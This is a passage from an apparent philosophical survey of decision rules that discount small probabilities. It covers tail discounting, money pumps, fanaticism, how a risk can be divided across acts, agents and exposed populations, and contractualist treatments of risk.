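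We can apply this to the original two tickets with the same cutoff of 0.03. The basic ticket has a 0.49 chance of paying nothing, and removing 0.03 from the worst end reduces that chance to 0.46. Removing 0.03 from the best end eliminates the 0.01 chance of $100 and 0.02 of the chance of $10, leaving a 0.48 chance of $10. Dividing by the remaining probability of 0.94 gives the ticket a value of 0.48 × 10 ÷ 0.94, or about 5.1.

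The better ticket also has a 0.49 chance of paying nothing, which falls to 0.46. At the best end, the rule removes the 0.02 chance of $100 and 0.01 of the chance of $10, again leaving a 0.48 chance of $10, so the value is the same. The tie-break compares 6 with 6.9 and picks the better ticket. Whether the tickets depend on one number or on two coins makes no difference, because the rule uses only the probability of each prize.

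The rule has to remove exactly the same amount from every prospect. If it removed only whole outcomes, it would remove 0.01 from the basic ticket and 0.02 from the better one. The basic ticket would then score 5.05 and the better one 5, so the better ticket would again rank lower.

We can also see why tail discounting respects dominance in general. Imagine laying out a prospect's outcomes along a line of length 1, from worst to best, and giving each outcome a length equal to its probability. Let *Q(p)* be the utility of the outcome at point *p*. Tail discounting cuts off both ends of the line and averages the utility of the rest:

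*V* = 1/(1 − 2*t*) × ∫ *Q(p)* d*p*, with *p* running from *t* to 1 − *t*.

If one option stochastically dominates another, its *Q(p)* is at least as high at every point on the line, so its average cannot be lower. If the averages are equal, the dominating option is better only in the ends that the rule cut off. The tie-break includes those ends, so it favours the dominating option as long as both expected utilities are finite.

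Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, arrived at a similar rule from a game in which every outcome is improbable. A machine picks a whole number between −1 and some very large number, and the player receives that many dollars. The game is clearly worth playing, but naive discounting again leaves nothing to evaluate. Ignoring improbable outcomes only until their total probability reaches the cutoff doesn't determine the game's value either, because a person could start with the low numbers, the high ones or some in the middle. Pruss starts at both ends and caps the extreme values instead of deleting them. An extremely good outcome counts as only as good as the best one that remains, and an extremely bad one as only as bad as the worst one that remains. If we cap a probability of 0.03 at each end of the two tickets, both are worth exactly 5.1.

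### Why redescribing outcomes no longer matters

Splitting an outcome into equally good parts changes nothing under tail discounting, because the parts are next to each other in the ranking and their probabilities add up to that of the original outcome.

We can check this with the homeowner, who ignores probabilities below 1 in 15,000. Asbestos, the worst outcome, has a probability of 1 in 10,000. Tail discounting removes 1 in 15,000 from that end, which leaves 1 in 30,000 and makes drilling worth about −2.3. If she lists blue and brown asbestos separately, the rule removes all of one colour and a third of the other, which also leaves 1 in 30,000. Listing 14,999 kinds of harmless plaster dust doesn't change the value either. She should therefore not drill, however she describes the results, whereas naive discounting gave −9, 1, −100,000 or no value at all depending on the description.

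Small differences in value also no longer cause problems. Barrington's two commanders each have a 0.4% chance of hitting an occupied building, and the rule removes 0.3 percentage points, leaving each with a 0.1% chance. Listing human extinction hour by hour no longer makes the rule ignore it, because all the extinctions are close together at the worst end. If their total probability is 1 in 6, the rule removes only a tiny part of it.

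Descriptions can still matter if one of them combines outcomes of very different value. Suppose blue asbestos has a utility of −199,000 and brown asbestos has one of −1,000. If the homeowner lists them as one outcome with their average utility of −100,000, drilling is worth −2.3 as before. If she lists them separately, tail discounting removes all of the probability of blue asbestos, because it is worse, and a third of the probability of brown. Drilling is then worth about 0.97, so she should drill. Tail discounting therefore fails this stricter test, which Smith proved that expected utility theory passes.

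This failure is much less serious than the one in naive discounting. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, treats an outcome as specifying every feature of the world that matters to its value. By that standard, listing both colours as one outcome leaves out something important, and the separate list is correct. Once the list includes everything that affects value, further detail makes no difference, whereas naive discounting has no such stopping point.

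### Long shots near the cutoff

Tail discounting still has a sharp boundary, and Beckstead and Thomas point out that this leads to strange results. If the probability of improving 10⁸⁰ lives is just below the cutoff and the probability of improving one life is just above it, the first prospect is never better than the second, even if the probabilities differ by only a few trillionths of a percent. The rule also treats a chance just above the cutoff that one person suffers for an hour as at least as bad as a chance just below it that 10⁸⁰ people suffer for a year.

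Above the cutoff, the rule can still favour extreme gambles. If *t* is 0.00001 and utility has no upper limit, a 0.000011 chance of a large enough prize is better than any particular sure benefit. A 0.00001 chance is not, although it seems hardly worse. Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, responds that the cutoff should be vague, like the point at which grains of sand become a heap. This explains why no exact figure seems right, but it does not help someone decide about a risk close to the boundary.

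### Independence and the money pump

Kosonen shows that tail discounting also violates Independence, the principle that mixing two prospects with the same third prospect, in the same proportion, keeps their ranking. This problem arises well away from the boundary between two nearly equal probabilities.

Suppose the cutoff is 0.01 and someone has to choose between receiving nothing and taking a gamble with an equal chance of winning $1 and losing $1,000,000. Under tail discounting, the gamble is worth about −$500,000, so receiving nothing is better.

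Now suppose the choice matters only if a wheel stops on red, which has a probability of 0.02. If it stops anywhere else, the player wins $1.

| Choice made for red | Chance of winning $1 | Chance of nothing | Chance of losing $1,000,000 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receive nothing | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Take the gamble | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 | 1 |

The loss has a probability of exactly 0.01, so removing the worst 0.01 gets rid of it. If the player chooses to receive nothing on red, the same step removes only half the chance of nothing. The gamble is now better, and it would still be better if the loss were a billion dollars or if the player stood to win only one cent more often.

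The gamble can also be far worse than a coin toss. Suppose it has a 99% chance of losing the million, and the wheel has a 1.01% chance of stopping on red. The total chance of losing is then just under 1%, so the rule still ignores that chance and prefers the gamble to receiving nothing.

This reversal exposes the player to a money pump, a series of choices that leaves someone certainly worse off than another available series would. The player starts with the gamble on red. Before the wheel spins, a trader offers a deal. If the player refuses it and the wheel stops on red, the trader will let the player swap the gamble for nothing. If the player pays half a cent now, the trader won't offer that swap.

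A player who thinks ahead knows that they would accept the swap on red, because receiving nothing is better than the gamble. Refusing the deal therefore amounts to choosing nothing on red, which is worth $0.99. Paying the trader leaves the player with the gamble on red and half a cent less, which is worth $0.995. So the player pays to avoid an offer they would have wanted to accept, even though they could have kept the gamble for free by refusing both the deal and the swap.

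One way to avoid this problem is resolute choice, which means making a plan and sticking to it unless something unexpected happens. A resolute player refuses to pay and keeps the gamble even if the wheel stops on red. Kosonen objects that the player is then choosing an even chance of losing a million dollars, with only $1 to gain, over a guarantee of losing nothing. A defender can reply that sticking to the plan makes an otherwise bad choice reasonable, but that is hard to accept when the loss can be as large as we like and almost certain once the wheel has stopped.

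Barrett gives a similar example in which the choice between two boxes depends on when the player evaluates the risk. Both boxes are "winners" with probability 0.1 and "losers" with probability 0.9. If they are winners, the safe box contains $1,000 and the risky one has an equal chance of containing $1,000,000 or nothing. If they are losers, the safe box contains $10 and the risky one contains $20. With a cutoff of 0.05, tail discounting values the safe box at $65 and the risky box at $20. But once the player learns whether the boxes are winners or losers, tail discounting favors the risky box in either case. The player therefore prefers the safe box now while knowing that this information will reverse the preference.

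Barrett responds to this kind of objection by arguing that opponents of cutoffs face similar problems. Kosonen agrees that people who maximize expected utility without an upper limit on utility are also open to money pumps, because they violate versions of Independence that cover infinitely many prospects. This weakens the case for abandoning tail discounting in favour of unbounded expected utility. However, those money pumps involve infinite mixtures, whereas Kosonen's example needs only a wheel, a gamble and three amounts of money.

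People can also make the risk in this example negligible by evaluating the gamble before they know whether they will face it. Half of those who take it will lose a million dollars, but the probability of that loss is negligible beforehand.

### Small changes to a large risk

Many people adopt a cutoff to avoid fanaticism. A decision rule is fanatical if, for any sure benefit and any tiny probability, there is some greater benefit that it would rather have at that probability than take the sure one. Tail discounting avoids this in a simple choice between a sure benefit and a tiny chance of a greater one, but Tarsney shows that it can be just as fanatical as expected value theory when an outcome is already fairly likely.

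Suppose there is a 50% risk that humanity will soon become extinct, and that survival would lead to a trillion good lives. One option would certainly produce a benefit worth 500 good lives, and another would reduce the risk of extinction by one in a billion, which is worth 1,000 good lives in expectation. Tail discounting with a cutoff of 1 in 10,000 favours reducing the risk, as expected value theory does, because the rule ignores only the ends of the ranking of outcomes and the reduction changes an outcome in the middle. If the initial risk were 1 in 20,000, the rule would ignore the whole risk and any reduction in it, except to break ties.

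Tarsney argues that most real choices about extinction are like the first case. A single donation might slightly reduce a risk that is already substantial, but nobody expects it to be the only thing that can save humanity. Similarly, a candidate usually has a moderate chance of winning an election, and one more vote raises that chance very slightly.

This is a drawback for anyone who wants a cutoff to ignore such small changes, but an advantage for anyone worried about splitting. Someone whose action would add one in a billion to a 50% risk of extinction cannot ignore the addition.

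Tarsney also proves that any rule that always ignores small changes in probability must give up something else. Suppose a person will always accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing any longer period of good life in exchange for one extra good day. There are 10,000 equally likely states, and she starts with 10,001 good days in each, or about 27 years. Someone offers her a trade that adds one day in every state but takes away 10,001 days in the first. She accepts because the gain is certain and the loss has a probability of only 1 in 10,000. She then accepts the same trade for the second state, and then for each of the others in turn.

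After 10,000 trades, she has gained 10,000 days and lost 10,001 days in every state. She is left with 10,000 days for certain, one fewer than she started with. She preferred the result of each trade to what she had before it, but she also prefers her original 10,001 days to the final 10,000, so her preferences form a cycle. Apart from the preference for sure improvements, the proof assumes only that every outcome can be improved on and that a better certain outcome is preferable to a worse certain one.

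Under tail discounting, she avoids the cycle by refusing the second trade. With a cutoff of 1 in 10,000, the first trade raises the value of her prospect from 10,001 days to 10,002, because the rule removes the one bad state. A second trade would add another bad state, and the rule would remove only one of the two, so the value would fall to about 10,001.9997 days.

Tarsney describes another rule, quantile discounting, that does ignore such changes throughout the ranking. It ranks each option's possible outcomes from worst to best, compares the two rankings, and ignores any advantage, however large, that one option has over only a small part of the ranking. Someone following this rule would accept all 10,000 trades. Tarsney considers the resulting cycle a serious drawback, though with a cutoff of 10⁻¹⁵ it would take at least 10¹⁵ steps to complete.

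### Final outcomes or changes from a baseline

So far, tail discounting has ranked final outcomes, including everything that would happen whatever we chose. Barrett considers a version that ranks only the changes an option makes to this baseline. For each state, we subtract the baseline outcome from the option's outcome, then rank the differences from greatest loss to greatest gain and remove *t* from each end.

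The two versions can disagree. Suppose a donor can give to a charity that will certainly save 1,000 lives or to a speculative research project with one chance in a billion billion of producing a billion billion billion lives. The project's expected value is a billion lives. If no lives would otherwise be at stake, both versions ignore the project's tiny chance of success and favour the charity.

Suppose these lives already have a 1% chance of coming about without the donor's help, and the cutoff is 1 in 10,000. The final-outcome version removes only a small part of that 1%. The project adds a tiny amount to a probability that counts, so this version favours the project. The baseline version subtracts whatever would have happened anyway. That leaves the project's one in a billion billion chance of making a difference, which this version ignores, so it favours the charity.

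Barrett leans towards the baseline version because people's choices should not depend on parts of the world they cannot affect. For example, the welfare of ancient Egyptians or of beings in a distant galaxy seems irrelevant to a choice between charities today. Under the final-outcome version, that welfare could affect the choice by changing which outcomes lie in the tails.

But the baseline version violates stochastic dominance. Suppose that five equally likely states contain 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 good lives respectively, before counting any that a person's choice adds. A modest option would add one life in each state. A bold option would add 1,000 lives in the first state and none in the others. With a cutoff of 0.2, the baseline version ignores the 1,000 lives and favours the modest option. The possible totals, each equally likely, are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 lives under the modest option and 1, 2,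 3, 4 and 1,000 under the bold one. The bold option is therefore the better prospect if we care about how many lives there will be.

The choice between final outcomes and changes is part of a wider dilemma. Some lotteries contain only improbable outcomes, so anyone who ignores small probabilities needs a procedure for deciding which ones to ignore. In *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, Cibinel (2023) argues that any such procedure either gives fanatical verdicts as bad as those of expected utility theory or leads to cyclic preferences. Cibinel argues that letting the cutoff vary with the context still leads to one of these two problems.

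The donor's choice shows the fanatical side of the dilemma, since a 1% baseline chance is enough to make the final-outcome version favour the research project. Barrett, drawing on Cibinel, illustrates the cyclic side with three options:

| Chance of each state | Cold pays | Medium pays | Hot pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,050 | $1,000,100 |
| 5% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,050 | $100 |
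| 5% | $1,000,000 | $50 | $100 |

Suppose the cutoff is 0.05 and a person starts with Cold. Compared with this baseline, Medium gives a 0.95 chance of gaining $50 and a 0.05 chance of losing $999,950. Under the baseline version, the person ignores the loss and switches to Medium. Compared with Medium, the new baseline, Hot offers the same chances of the same gain and loss, so the person switches to Hot.

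But compared with Hot, Cold gives a 0.1 chance of gaining $999,900 and a 0.9 chance of losing $100. Removing 0.05 of probability from each tail still leaves a 0.05 chance of the large gain, so the person would pay a considerable amount to switch back to Cold.

The two switches divide a 10% risk of losing almost a million dollars into two 5% risks, and the baseline version ignores each in turn. If the person had compared Hot directly with Cold, the rule would have counted half of the 10% risk and rejected Hot. So under the baseline version, people can't divide a risk by redescribing its outcomes, but they can still divide it by resetting the baseline after each step.

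The final-outcome version avoids this cycle because it gives each option a single value, whichever option the person has now. With the same cutoff, Cold is worth $1,000,000, Medium about $1,000,050, and Hot about $944,500. The person may switch to Medium but should then refuse Hot.

### Which prospect to evaluate

Even the final-outcome version evaluates only the prospect that someone gives it. Suppose the cutoff is 1 in 10,000 and an act has an independent one-in-a-million chance of killing somebody. If nothing else in the prospect carries a risk of death, the rule ignores this chance except to break ties.

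If the person instead evaluates a thousand such acts together, the chance of at least one death is about 1 in 1,000. The rule removes 1 in 10,000 and leaves about nine-tenths of the risk to weigh against the benefits. But if the person divides the acts into ten batches of a hundred, each batch has a risk just under 1 in 10,000, and the rule ignores the risk from every batch.

Pruss suggests applying the rule to policies instead of individual decisions, so that small chances count if they come up often enough. This changes the prospect being evaluated but not the rule itself. Tail discounting can rank the outcomes of one act or a thousand, but it does not determine how many acts the prospect should include.

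## Dividing a risk across acts, periods, agents and exposed persons

Blue and brown asbestos are parts of a single danger created by one decision to drill. By contrast, someone who shoots at two people acts twice and can stop after the first shot. Years, decision-makers and potential victims are also separate in fact, not just in someone's description. Ranking outcomes from worst to best therefore does not settle whether to compare the cutoff with the risk for each act, year, decision-maker or potential victim, or with the total risk.

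### Two skiers and one rifle

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith gave the standard example of dividing a risk by act in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). As Tarsney retells it in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, two skiers are heading down a mountain on different paths. Each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless a bystander shoots that skier dead. The bystander believes that she ought to kill a culpable attacker to save others but must never kill an innocent person, whatever the benefit. She can't tell whether the skiers know what they are about to do.

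The shooter can almost never be certain that someone is guilty, so she needs a cutoff if she is ever to shoot. Suppose she ignores any chance below 5% that her target is innocent, and each of two skiers independently has a 4.9% chance of being innocent. Then she ought to shoot the skier on the left, and she ought to shoot the skier on the right. But if she shoots both, the chance of killing at least one innocent person is 1 − 0.951², or about 9.6%. That is above the cutoff, so she must not shoot both.

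The same conflict arises at any cutoff between 0 and 1, because two independent chances just below the cutoff always combine to exceed it. Jackson and Smith also suppose that the bystander is a good enough shot to hit both skiers with one bullet. If she applies the cutoff to each pull of the trigger, she is permitted to kill both skiers with two bullets but not with one.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* (2008), defend the cutoff by grounding the ban on killing in what each individual is entitled to object to. Each skier can object to a 4.9% chance of being killed while innocent. Nobody faces a 9.6% chance, because the two skiers together are not a third person with rights of their own. The bystander may therefore shoot both, whether with one bullet or two.

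This defence works only when the acts endanger different people. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, points out that the conflict returns if two acts each expose the same person to a risk just below the cutoff. Huemer grants that such cases are rarer, but they are common when a risk is divided by period, because many of the same people are exposed again the following year. Suppose a factory gives its neighbour a 1 in 20,000 chance of death each year. A regulator who renews its licence annually can find the risk below Buffon's cutoff of 1 in 10,000 every time, although over forty years it comes to about 1 in 500. The regulator could close the factory at any renewal, so each renewal is a separate decision.

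Huemer's main objection is that a rule based on each person's risk ignores how many people share it. Suppose the cutoff is 10%, and a soldier in a just war can end it in any of three ways, each of which would save many more lives than it cost:

- He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant.
- He can bomb a building containing 500 people, with a 10% chance that all of them are innocent and a 90% chance that none of them is.
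- He can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants, and destroy it with a nuclear missile.

The rule forbids the shooting but permits destroying a city, because each inhabitant of the ten cities has only a 10% chance of being killed, even though a million innocent people will certainly die. Aboodi and colleagues' defence thus removes the conflict between acts but makes it easier to divide a risk among people.

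### Is "each but not both" a contradiction?

Being allowed to do either of two things but not both is not in general contradictory. In an example of Huemer's, a bomb disposal officer can defuse a bomb by cutting the red wire or the blue wire, but it explodes if she cuts both. Someone who promises not to do two harmless things together also remains free to do either one alone.

*Permissibility and the Aggregation of Risks* (Kirkpatrick 2017) uses this point to answer an argument about repeated risks in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance* (Dougherty 2013). Dougherty starts with two common beliefs. One is that we may not cure headaches, however many, instead of saving someone's life. The other is that we may expose a person to a negligible risk of death for their own small benefit, for example by driving a friend to the airport to spare her the subway.

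To show that these beliefs conflict, Dougherty imagines a patient who has swallowed a poison that causes a headache and then death. A reliable antidote is certain to save the patient's life but does nothing for the headache. A chancy antidote cures both but has a one in a billion chance of doing nothing. If the risk is negligible, a doctor may give one patient the chancy antidote. Dougherty infers that the doctor may also give it to any sequence of patients, one a day.

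In a long enough sequence, about one patient in every billion will almost certainly die while the others lose their headaches. Dougherty argues that if the doctor may make this result almost certain, then the doctor may also bring it about, which amounts to curing 999,999,999 headaches instead of saving a life.

According to Kirkpatrick, the inference from one patient to a sequence relies on an ambiguity. If ◆ stands for "it is permissible that" and *A*₁ for treating the first patient with the chancy antidote, "the doctor may treat any sequence of patients this way" can mean either

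◆*A*₁ and ◆*A*₂ and … and ◆*A*ₙ

or

◆(*A*₁ and *A*₂ and … and *A*ₙ).

The upper line gives a separate permission for each patient, while the lower one gives a single permission to treat them all. Accepting small risks supports only the separate permissions, but Dougherty's conclusion requires the single one. Kirkpatrick thinks the single permission can fail because risks build up. If firing a gun at one person has a 1 in 4 chance of causing serious harm, firing at two people has a 7 in 16 chance of seriously harming at least one of them.

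This answers the charge of contradiction, but it gives the doctor no reason to stop at any particular patient. If the doctor may treat some patients this way but not all, then at some point the doctor must give the next patient the reliable antidote, even though that patient's situation is exactly like everyone else's. Lazar's *Limited Aggregation and Risk* raises the possibility that running such risks repeatedly remains permissible, even when we know that some of them will end in serious harm.

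Huemer sharpens the problem with a principle called Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong. If a person may do each of two things whether or not she does the other, then she may do both. The bomb case is consistent with this principle, because the officer may not cut the red wire if she also cuts the blue one. In the skier case, however, shooting one skier does not change the other's chance of being innocent or the number of people in the path of the avalanche. If the bystander loses her permission to shoot the second skier, it can only be because she has already run a risk by shooting the first. She is then applying the cutoff to her accumulated risk rather than to each shot.

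Jackson and Smith's case is also harder than Dougherty's because it involves obligations. Someone who may do either of two things but not both can comply by doing just one. But under the cutoff, the bystander ought to shoot the skier on the left, ought to shoot the skier on the right, and ought not to shoot both, so she will break at least one of these requirements whatever she does.

### From a thousand agents to a single choice

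Tarsney avoids the conflict by assessing only individual choices, so a combination of acts has no risk of its own to compare with the cutoff. On this view, which Tarsney calls Minimalism, the bystander ought to shoot each skier, so she ought to shoot both. If she shoots both with one bullet, she still makes two choices, one about each skier, and carries them out with a single movement.

Now suppose that her only options are to kill both skiers with one bullet or spare both. She then faces a single choice, and firing has a 9.6% chance of killing an innocent person, so she must not fire. Whether she may kill two people with one bullet therefore depends on whether she could have killed them separately. Tarsney admits that this is extremely counterintuitive, but argues that anyone who combines an absolute ban with a cutoff must draw an equally strange line somewhere.

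The argument begins with one person who may run a 1% risk of killing somebody innocent in order to save ten innocent people. It then extends the permission in small steps:

1. A thousand people may each run such a risk, independently and at different times and places.
2. One person may run a thousand such risks over a lifetime.
3. That person may run them all at once, by pressing a thousand buttons. (Tarsney imagines an alien with a thousand fingers.)
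4. The alien may instead press one master button that does the same as all the others.
5. The alien may press the master button even if there are no other buttons, so that there is only one choice to make.
6. The alien may press it even if the risks are linked in such a way that exactly ten innocent people will die.
7. The alien may press it even knowing the names of the ten people.

The last step allows someone to kill ten known innocent people to save 10,000, which is what an absolute ban is supposed to prevent. The chance that at least one innocent person dies is already about 99.996% at the first step. The first five steps change only how the same thousand risks are distributed among people, times, movements and choices.

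Tarsney thinks the least bad option is to stop before step 5, as Minimalism does. Anyone who prefers to add up each person's risks has to stop before step 2. On that view, a thousand people may run the risks between them but one person may not run them all, and someone who has used up what Tarsney calls a "moral risk budget" may not save ten people when a newcomer may. Tarsney sees no reasonable way to reject step 1.

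### Many agents, each with a negligible chance

A risk spread over a thousand people, as in step 1, is difficult to add up because no one makes all the decisions. The asteroid case from Kosonen's thesis shows how much harm can result. Suppose 100,000 operators each control a defence system, and each system has an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of stopping an asteroid that will otherwise hit the Earth. Trying has a small cost. For each operator, there are three possible states:

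| | The asteroid hits either way | This operator's attempt makes the difference | The asteroid misses either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try | Collision and small cost | No collision, small cost | No collision, small cost |
| Do nothing | Collision | Collision | No collision |

The middle state has a probability of at most 1 in 20,000, so an operator who ignores states with a probability below 1 in 10,000 ignores it. In the other two states, trying only makes the outcome worse, so the operator does nothing. If all the operators reason this way, the asteroid hits, even though they would have had a 99.3% chance of stopping it if they had all tried.

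Under tail discounting, the result depends on how many others each operator expects to try. Suppose the cutoff is again 1 in 10,000, and the asteroid is sure to hit if nobody tries. If an operator expects at most one other to try, the chance of survival stays below the cutoff even with the operator's own attempt, so the rule ignores it. If at least two others will try, the operator's attempt brings the total above the cutoff, so the attempt counts at least in part. If thousands of others will try, the attempt counts in full, because it changes the probability of an outcome in the middle of the ranking. Tail discounting can therefore give operators a reason to join an effort already under way, but not to start one.

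Kosonen calls this an Each-We Dilemma, Parfit's term for cases in which each person does better by a theory's standards but the group does worse. Unlike the prisoner's dilemma, it does not require anyone to be selfish. The operators may all be altruists who accept the same theory and want the same result.

People usually justify such small contributions, including a single vote in a large election, by their expected benefit. An operator who ignores very small probabilities can't use this argument, but Parfit offers another. He thought that someone can act wrongly without harming anybody, by adding to a group of acts that together cause harm. Similarly, people can have a duty to add to a group of acts that together do good, even if their own contribution benefits nobody. On this view, each operator should try because the attempts would together probably save the Earth.

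One objection is that no single agent imposes or controls the total risk. Each operator decides only whether to add a 1 in 20,000 chance, and that decision does not affect what the other 99,999 do. What everyone could achieve together does not by itself explain why one person should take on the burden of trying.

Kosonen discusses several possible explanations. One is that groups, like individuals, have reasons to act, and that their members get reasons to act from the group's. Another is the philosopher Julia Nefsky's argument that an act can help cause a result without making a difference to whether it happens, as long as the result is still in doubt and depends on whether enough people act. But Kosonen notes that Nefsky may not want to apply this to the asteroid, where one successful attempt is enough whatever the others do. A rule-consequentialist, who follows the rules whose general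 acceptance would have the best results, would presumably tell the operators to try.

A further explanation comes from evidential decision theory, which ranks acts by the results a person should expect on learning that she has chosen them. If the operators think alike, one operator's decision to try is evidence that many others will try too, and the chance of success given that decision may be well above the cutoff. The problem remains if the operators don't think alike, because one operator's decision is then poor evidence of what the others will do.

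Whichever explanation we accept, we also have to decide whose acts belong to the set. Huemer uses juries to show how awkward this is. Suppose a jury must keep the risk of punishing an innocent person below 5%. If it has to count the risks that other juries have taken, each new conviction requires stronger proof than the last, until no jury can convict anyone. If it counts only its own risks, the proof needed to convict a defendant depends on the jurors' past service. A jury that has already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence may need 99% certainty in its next trial, while a new jury needs only 95%.

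There is also no obvious limit on how far away the other agents can be. Kosonen imagines many planets, each with its own approaching asteroid and a single defence system with a tiny chance of success. If the inhabitants of each planet ignore the others, none of them tries and every planet is lost, although enough attempts would probably have saved at least one. If they take the other planets into account, whether they should defend their own depends on what is happening in distant galaxies. Kosonen concludes that counting more agents means a group will less often do badly by ignoring small chances, but it also makes our choices depend more on remote facts that we cannot know.

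Counting more agents makes no difference if they all meet the same Pascal's mugger, because either he has magical powers or he does not.

Even the combined effect of all the acts can fall below some cutoffs. Using another estimate, Kosonen calculates that a $10,000 donation to AI safety would reduce the probability of an AI-driven catastrophe over the next century by about 1 in 10 billion, and that $1 billion, equivalent to 100,000 such donations, would reduce it by 1 in 100,000. Kosonen considers this combined reduction non-negligible. It is above Condorcet's cutoff of 1 in 144,768 but below Buffon's.

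### A negligible risk in every district

A single decision-maker can also divide a risk by considering the exposed people in small groups. In *Against the de minimis principle*, Björn Lundgren and Orri Stefánsson argue that no cutoff suits populations of every size. A 1 in 10,000 lifetime risk of death might seem negligible in a group of 100 people, since it would probably kill none of them. If each of 10²⁰ people faced a lifetime risk of one in a trillion, about 100 million of them would die, though the philosopher Martin Peterson wrote that no one seems to doubt that a risk of this size is negligible.

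A defender of cutoffs can reply that the right cutoff depends on the context, including how many people are exposed. Suppose a one-in-a-million risk of death is negligible when it falls on 100,000 people or fewer, but not when it falls on more. Now suppose a new chemical would give everyone in a country of 1,000 districts, each with 10,000 people, an independent one-in-a-million chance of dying. Each district council can treat the risk as negligible and approve the chemical, but a national regulator applying the same rule cannot, because 10 million people are exposed.

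| Group considered | People exposed | Expected deaths | Chance of at least one death |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 1 | 0.000001 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| One street | 100 | 0.0001 | Just under 1 in 10,000 |
| One district | 10,000 | 0.01 | About 1% |
| Whole country | 10,000,000 | 10 | About 99.995% |

Using a fixed cutoff for the chance of at least one death in the group doesn't help. Under Buffon's cutoff, the district councils would have to consider the risk, but if each of the 100,000 streets decided for itself, each street's risk would be just small enough to ignore.

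Lundgren and Stefánsson's dilemma for defenders of cutoffs comes from this choice of level. If people apply the cutoff locally, they may ignore an almost certain death, although the point of a cutoff is to ignore risks that will almost certainly make no difference. If they apply it to the whole population, they have to include everyone who will be exposed in the future and allow for the other risks those people will face, such as chemicals not yet introduced. Nobody can do that reliably, so the cutoff no longer saves any effort. If they may choose either level, the same rule gives contradictory answers.

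The country in the example could easily avoid the local mistake by multiplying one in a million by 10 million. Deciding which future people and which other chemicals to include is harder. The second half of the dilemma is therefore more convincing for a long series of decisions than for a single chemical with a known population.

Considering the whole population also works only if people's risks are at least partly independent. Suppose the chemical is almost certainly harmless, but there is a one-in-a-million chance that it is lethal to everyone. Each person's risk is still one in a million and the expected number of deaths is still ten. But the chance of any deaths is now one in a million for a street, a district or the whole country. Even the national regulator could ignore this risk under Buffon's cutoff, although 10 million people might die. A cutoff for the probability of any deaths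 is therefore a poor substitute for population risk, in the sense of expected deaths.

### Complaints considered one person at a time

Some moral theories assess a risk separately for each person on principle. One is contractualism, which T. M. Scanlon developed as an alternative to adding up everyone's benefits and harms. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) explains that, under contractualism, an act is permissible only if it follows from a principle that nobody can reasonably reject. A natural way to apply this test is to compare the strongest complaint any individual has against each option. In Scanlon's example, a technician in a television studio is receiving painful electric shocks, and rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Millions of viewers would be annoyed, but none of them has a complaint as strong as his, so the rescuers should help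 him.

When harm is uncertain, ex ante contractualism makes the strength of each person's complaint proportional to their chance of being harmed. *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) is a leading defence of this view. In one of its examples, a virus threatens a million children. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a lesser injury. A second would protect most of them completely, but would leave each child with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. If the second vaccine is a gamble in every child's interest, no child has a strong enough complaint against it, although about 1,000 children will probably die. If 1,000 identified children were instead certain to die because of their genes, each of them would have a full complaint, and the first vaccine would be the right choice.

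Ex ante contractualism does not need a cutoff, because it multiplies harms by their probabilities as expected utility theory does. But it doesn't add the results across people, so spreading a risk over more people weakens each person's complaint. If the population is large enough, a death that is certain to happen to someone can count for less than an injury.

Steuwer examines this problem using a series of cases from the philosopher Michael Otsuka. Officials must contain a deadly pathogen and have two ways to do it. One will cause Bob Johnson, who lives in Florida, to lose his leg. The other will kill exactly one of 40 million Californians. If each Californian has a 1 in 40 million chance of being the victim, each has only a trivial complaint, and the officials should let one of them die to save Johnson's leg.

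Steuwer resists this result when the victim's identity is already settled. Suppose a cloud of dust will kill the one Californian with a particular genetic predisposition. Nobody knows who that is, yet that person is certain to die and so has a full complaint. But if a giant roulette wheel will pick the victim at random, no Californian is already certain to die, and Steuwer accepts that the officials may choose California. Otsuka thinks they should save the Californian in both cases. It is hard to see why the wheel should make so much difference, since in both cases the officials know that one person will die but not who.

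Ex post contractualists consider the complaints that people would have once the outcome was known. Whoever the wheel kills has a complaint against death, which outweighs Johnson's. If each Californian instead faces a separate gun with an independent 1 in 40 million chance of firing, there is a 63% chance of at least one death, a 26% chance of at least two and an 8% chance of at least three. Steuwer suggests that ex post contractualists should discount the complaint of the worst-off Californian, whoever that turns out to be, by the 37% chance that nobody dies, the complaint of the second worst-off by the 74% chance that fewer than two people die, and so on. The worst-off Californian's complaint then depends on the chance that anyone dies, so it doesn't disappear when the danger is divided among more people.

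Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that contractualists should adopt an ex post approach, because judging each person's prospects in advance has consequences they would find very hard to accept. But giving the victim's complaint its full weight seems to rule out flying and building bridges, which are almost certain to kill someone eventually. Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, doubts that contractualists can escape this difficulty, and argues that their principles for risk either rule out all action or add harms together after all.

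### Better for each person but worse overall

A cutoff produces a similar disagreement between individuals and groups even for someone who accepts adding up benefits and harms. Kosonen illustrates this with the gun fired into the air at a celebration. Suppose there are 20,000 people in the crowd and a 50% chance that the falling bullet will seriously injure one of them. Each person then has a 1 in 40,000 chance of being hit. The shot gives each person a few seconds of excitement, with a utility of 1, and the injury has a utility of −1,000,000.

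With a cutoff of 1 in 10,000, each person's risk is negligible, so the shot is worth 1 to each of them. For the crowd as a whole, the 50% chance of an injury is far above the cutoff, so it counts. The shot's total value is therefore 20,000 − 500,000 = −480,000, which makes it much worse overall even though it is better for each person.

Expected utility theory avoids this disagreement. The shot is worth 1 − 25, or −24, to each person, and so −480,000 to the crowd of 20,000. Tail discounting still produces the disagreement, because it ignores the whole of one person's 1 in 40,000 risk but removes only a tiny part of the crowd's 50% risk, which leaves the crowd's total at exactly −480,000.

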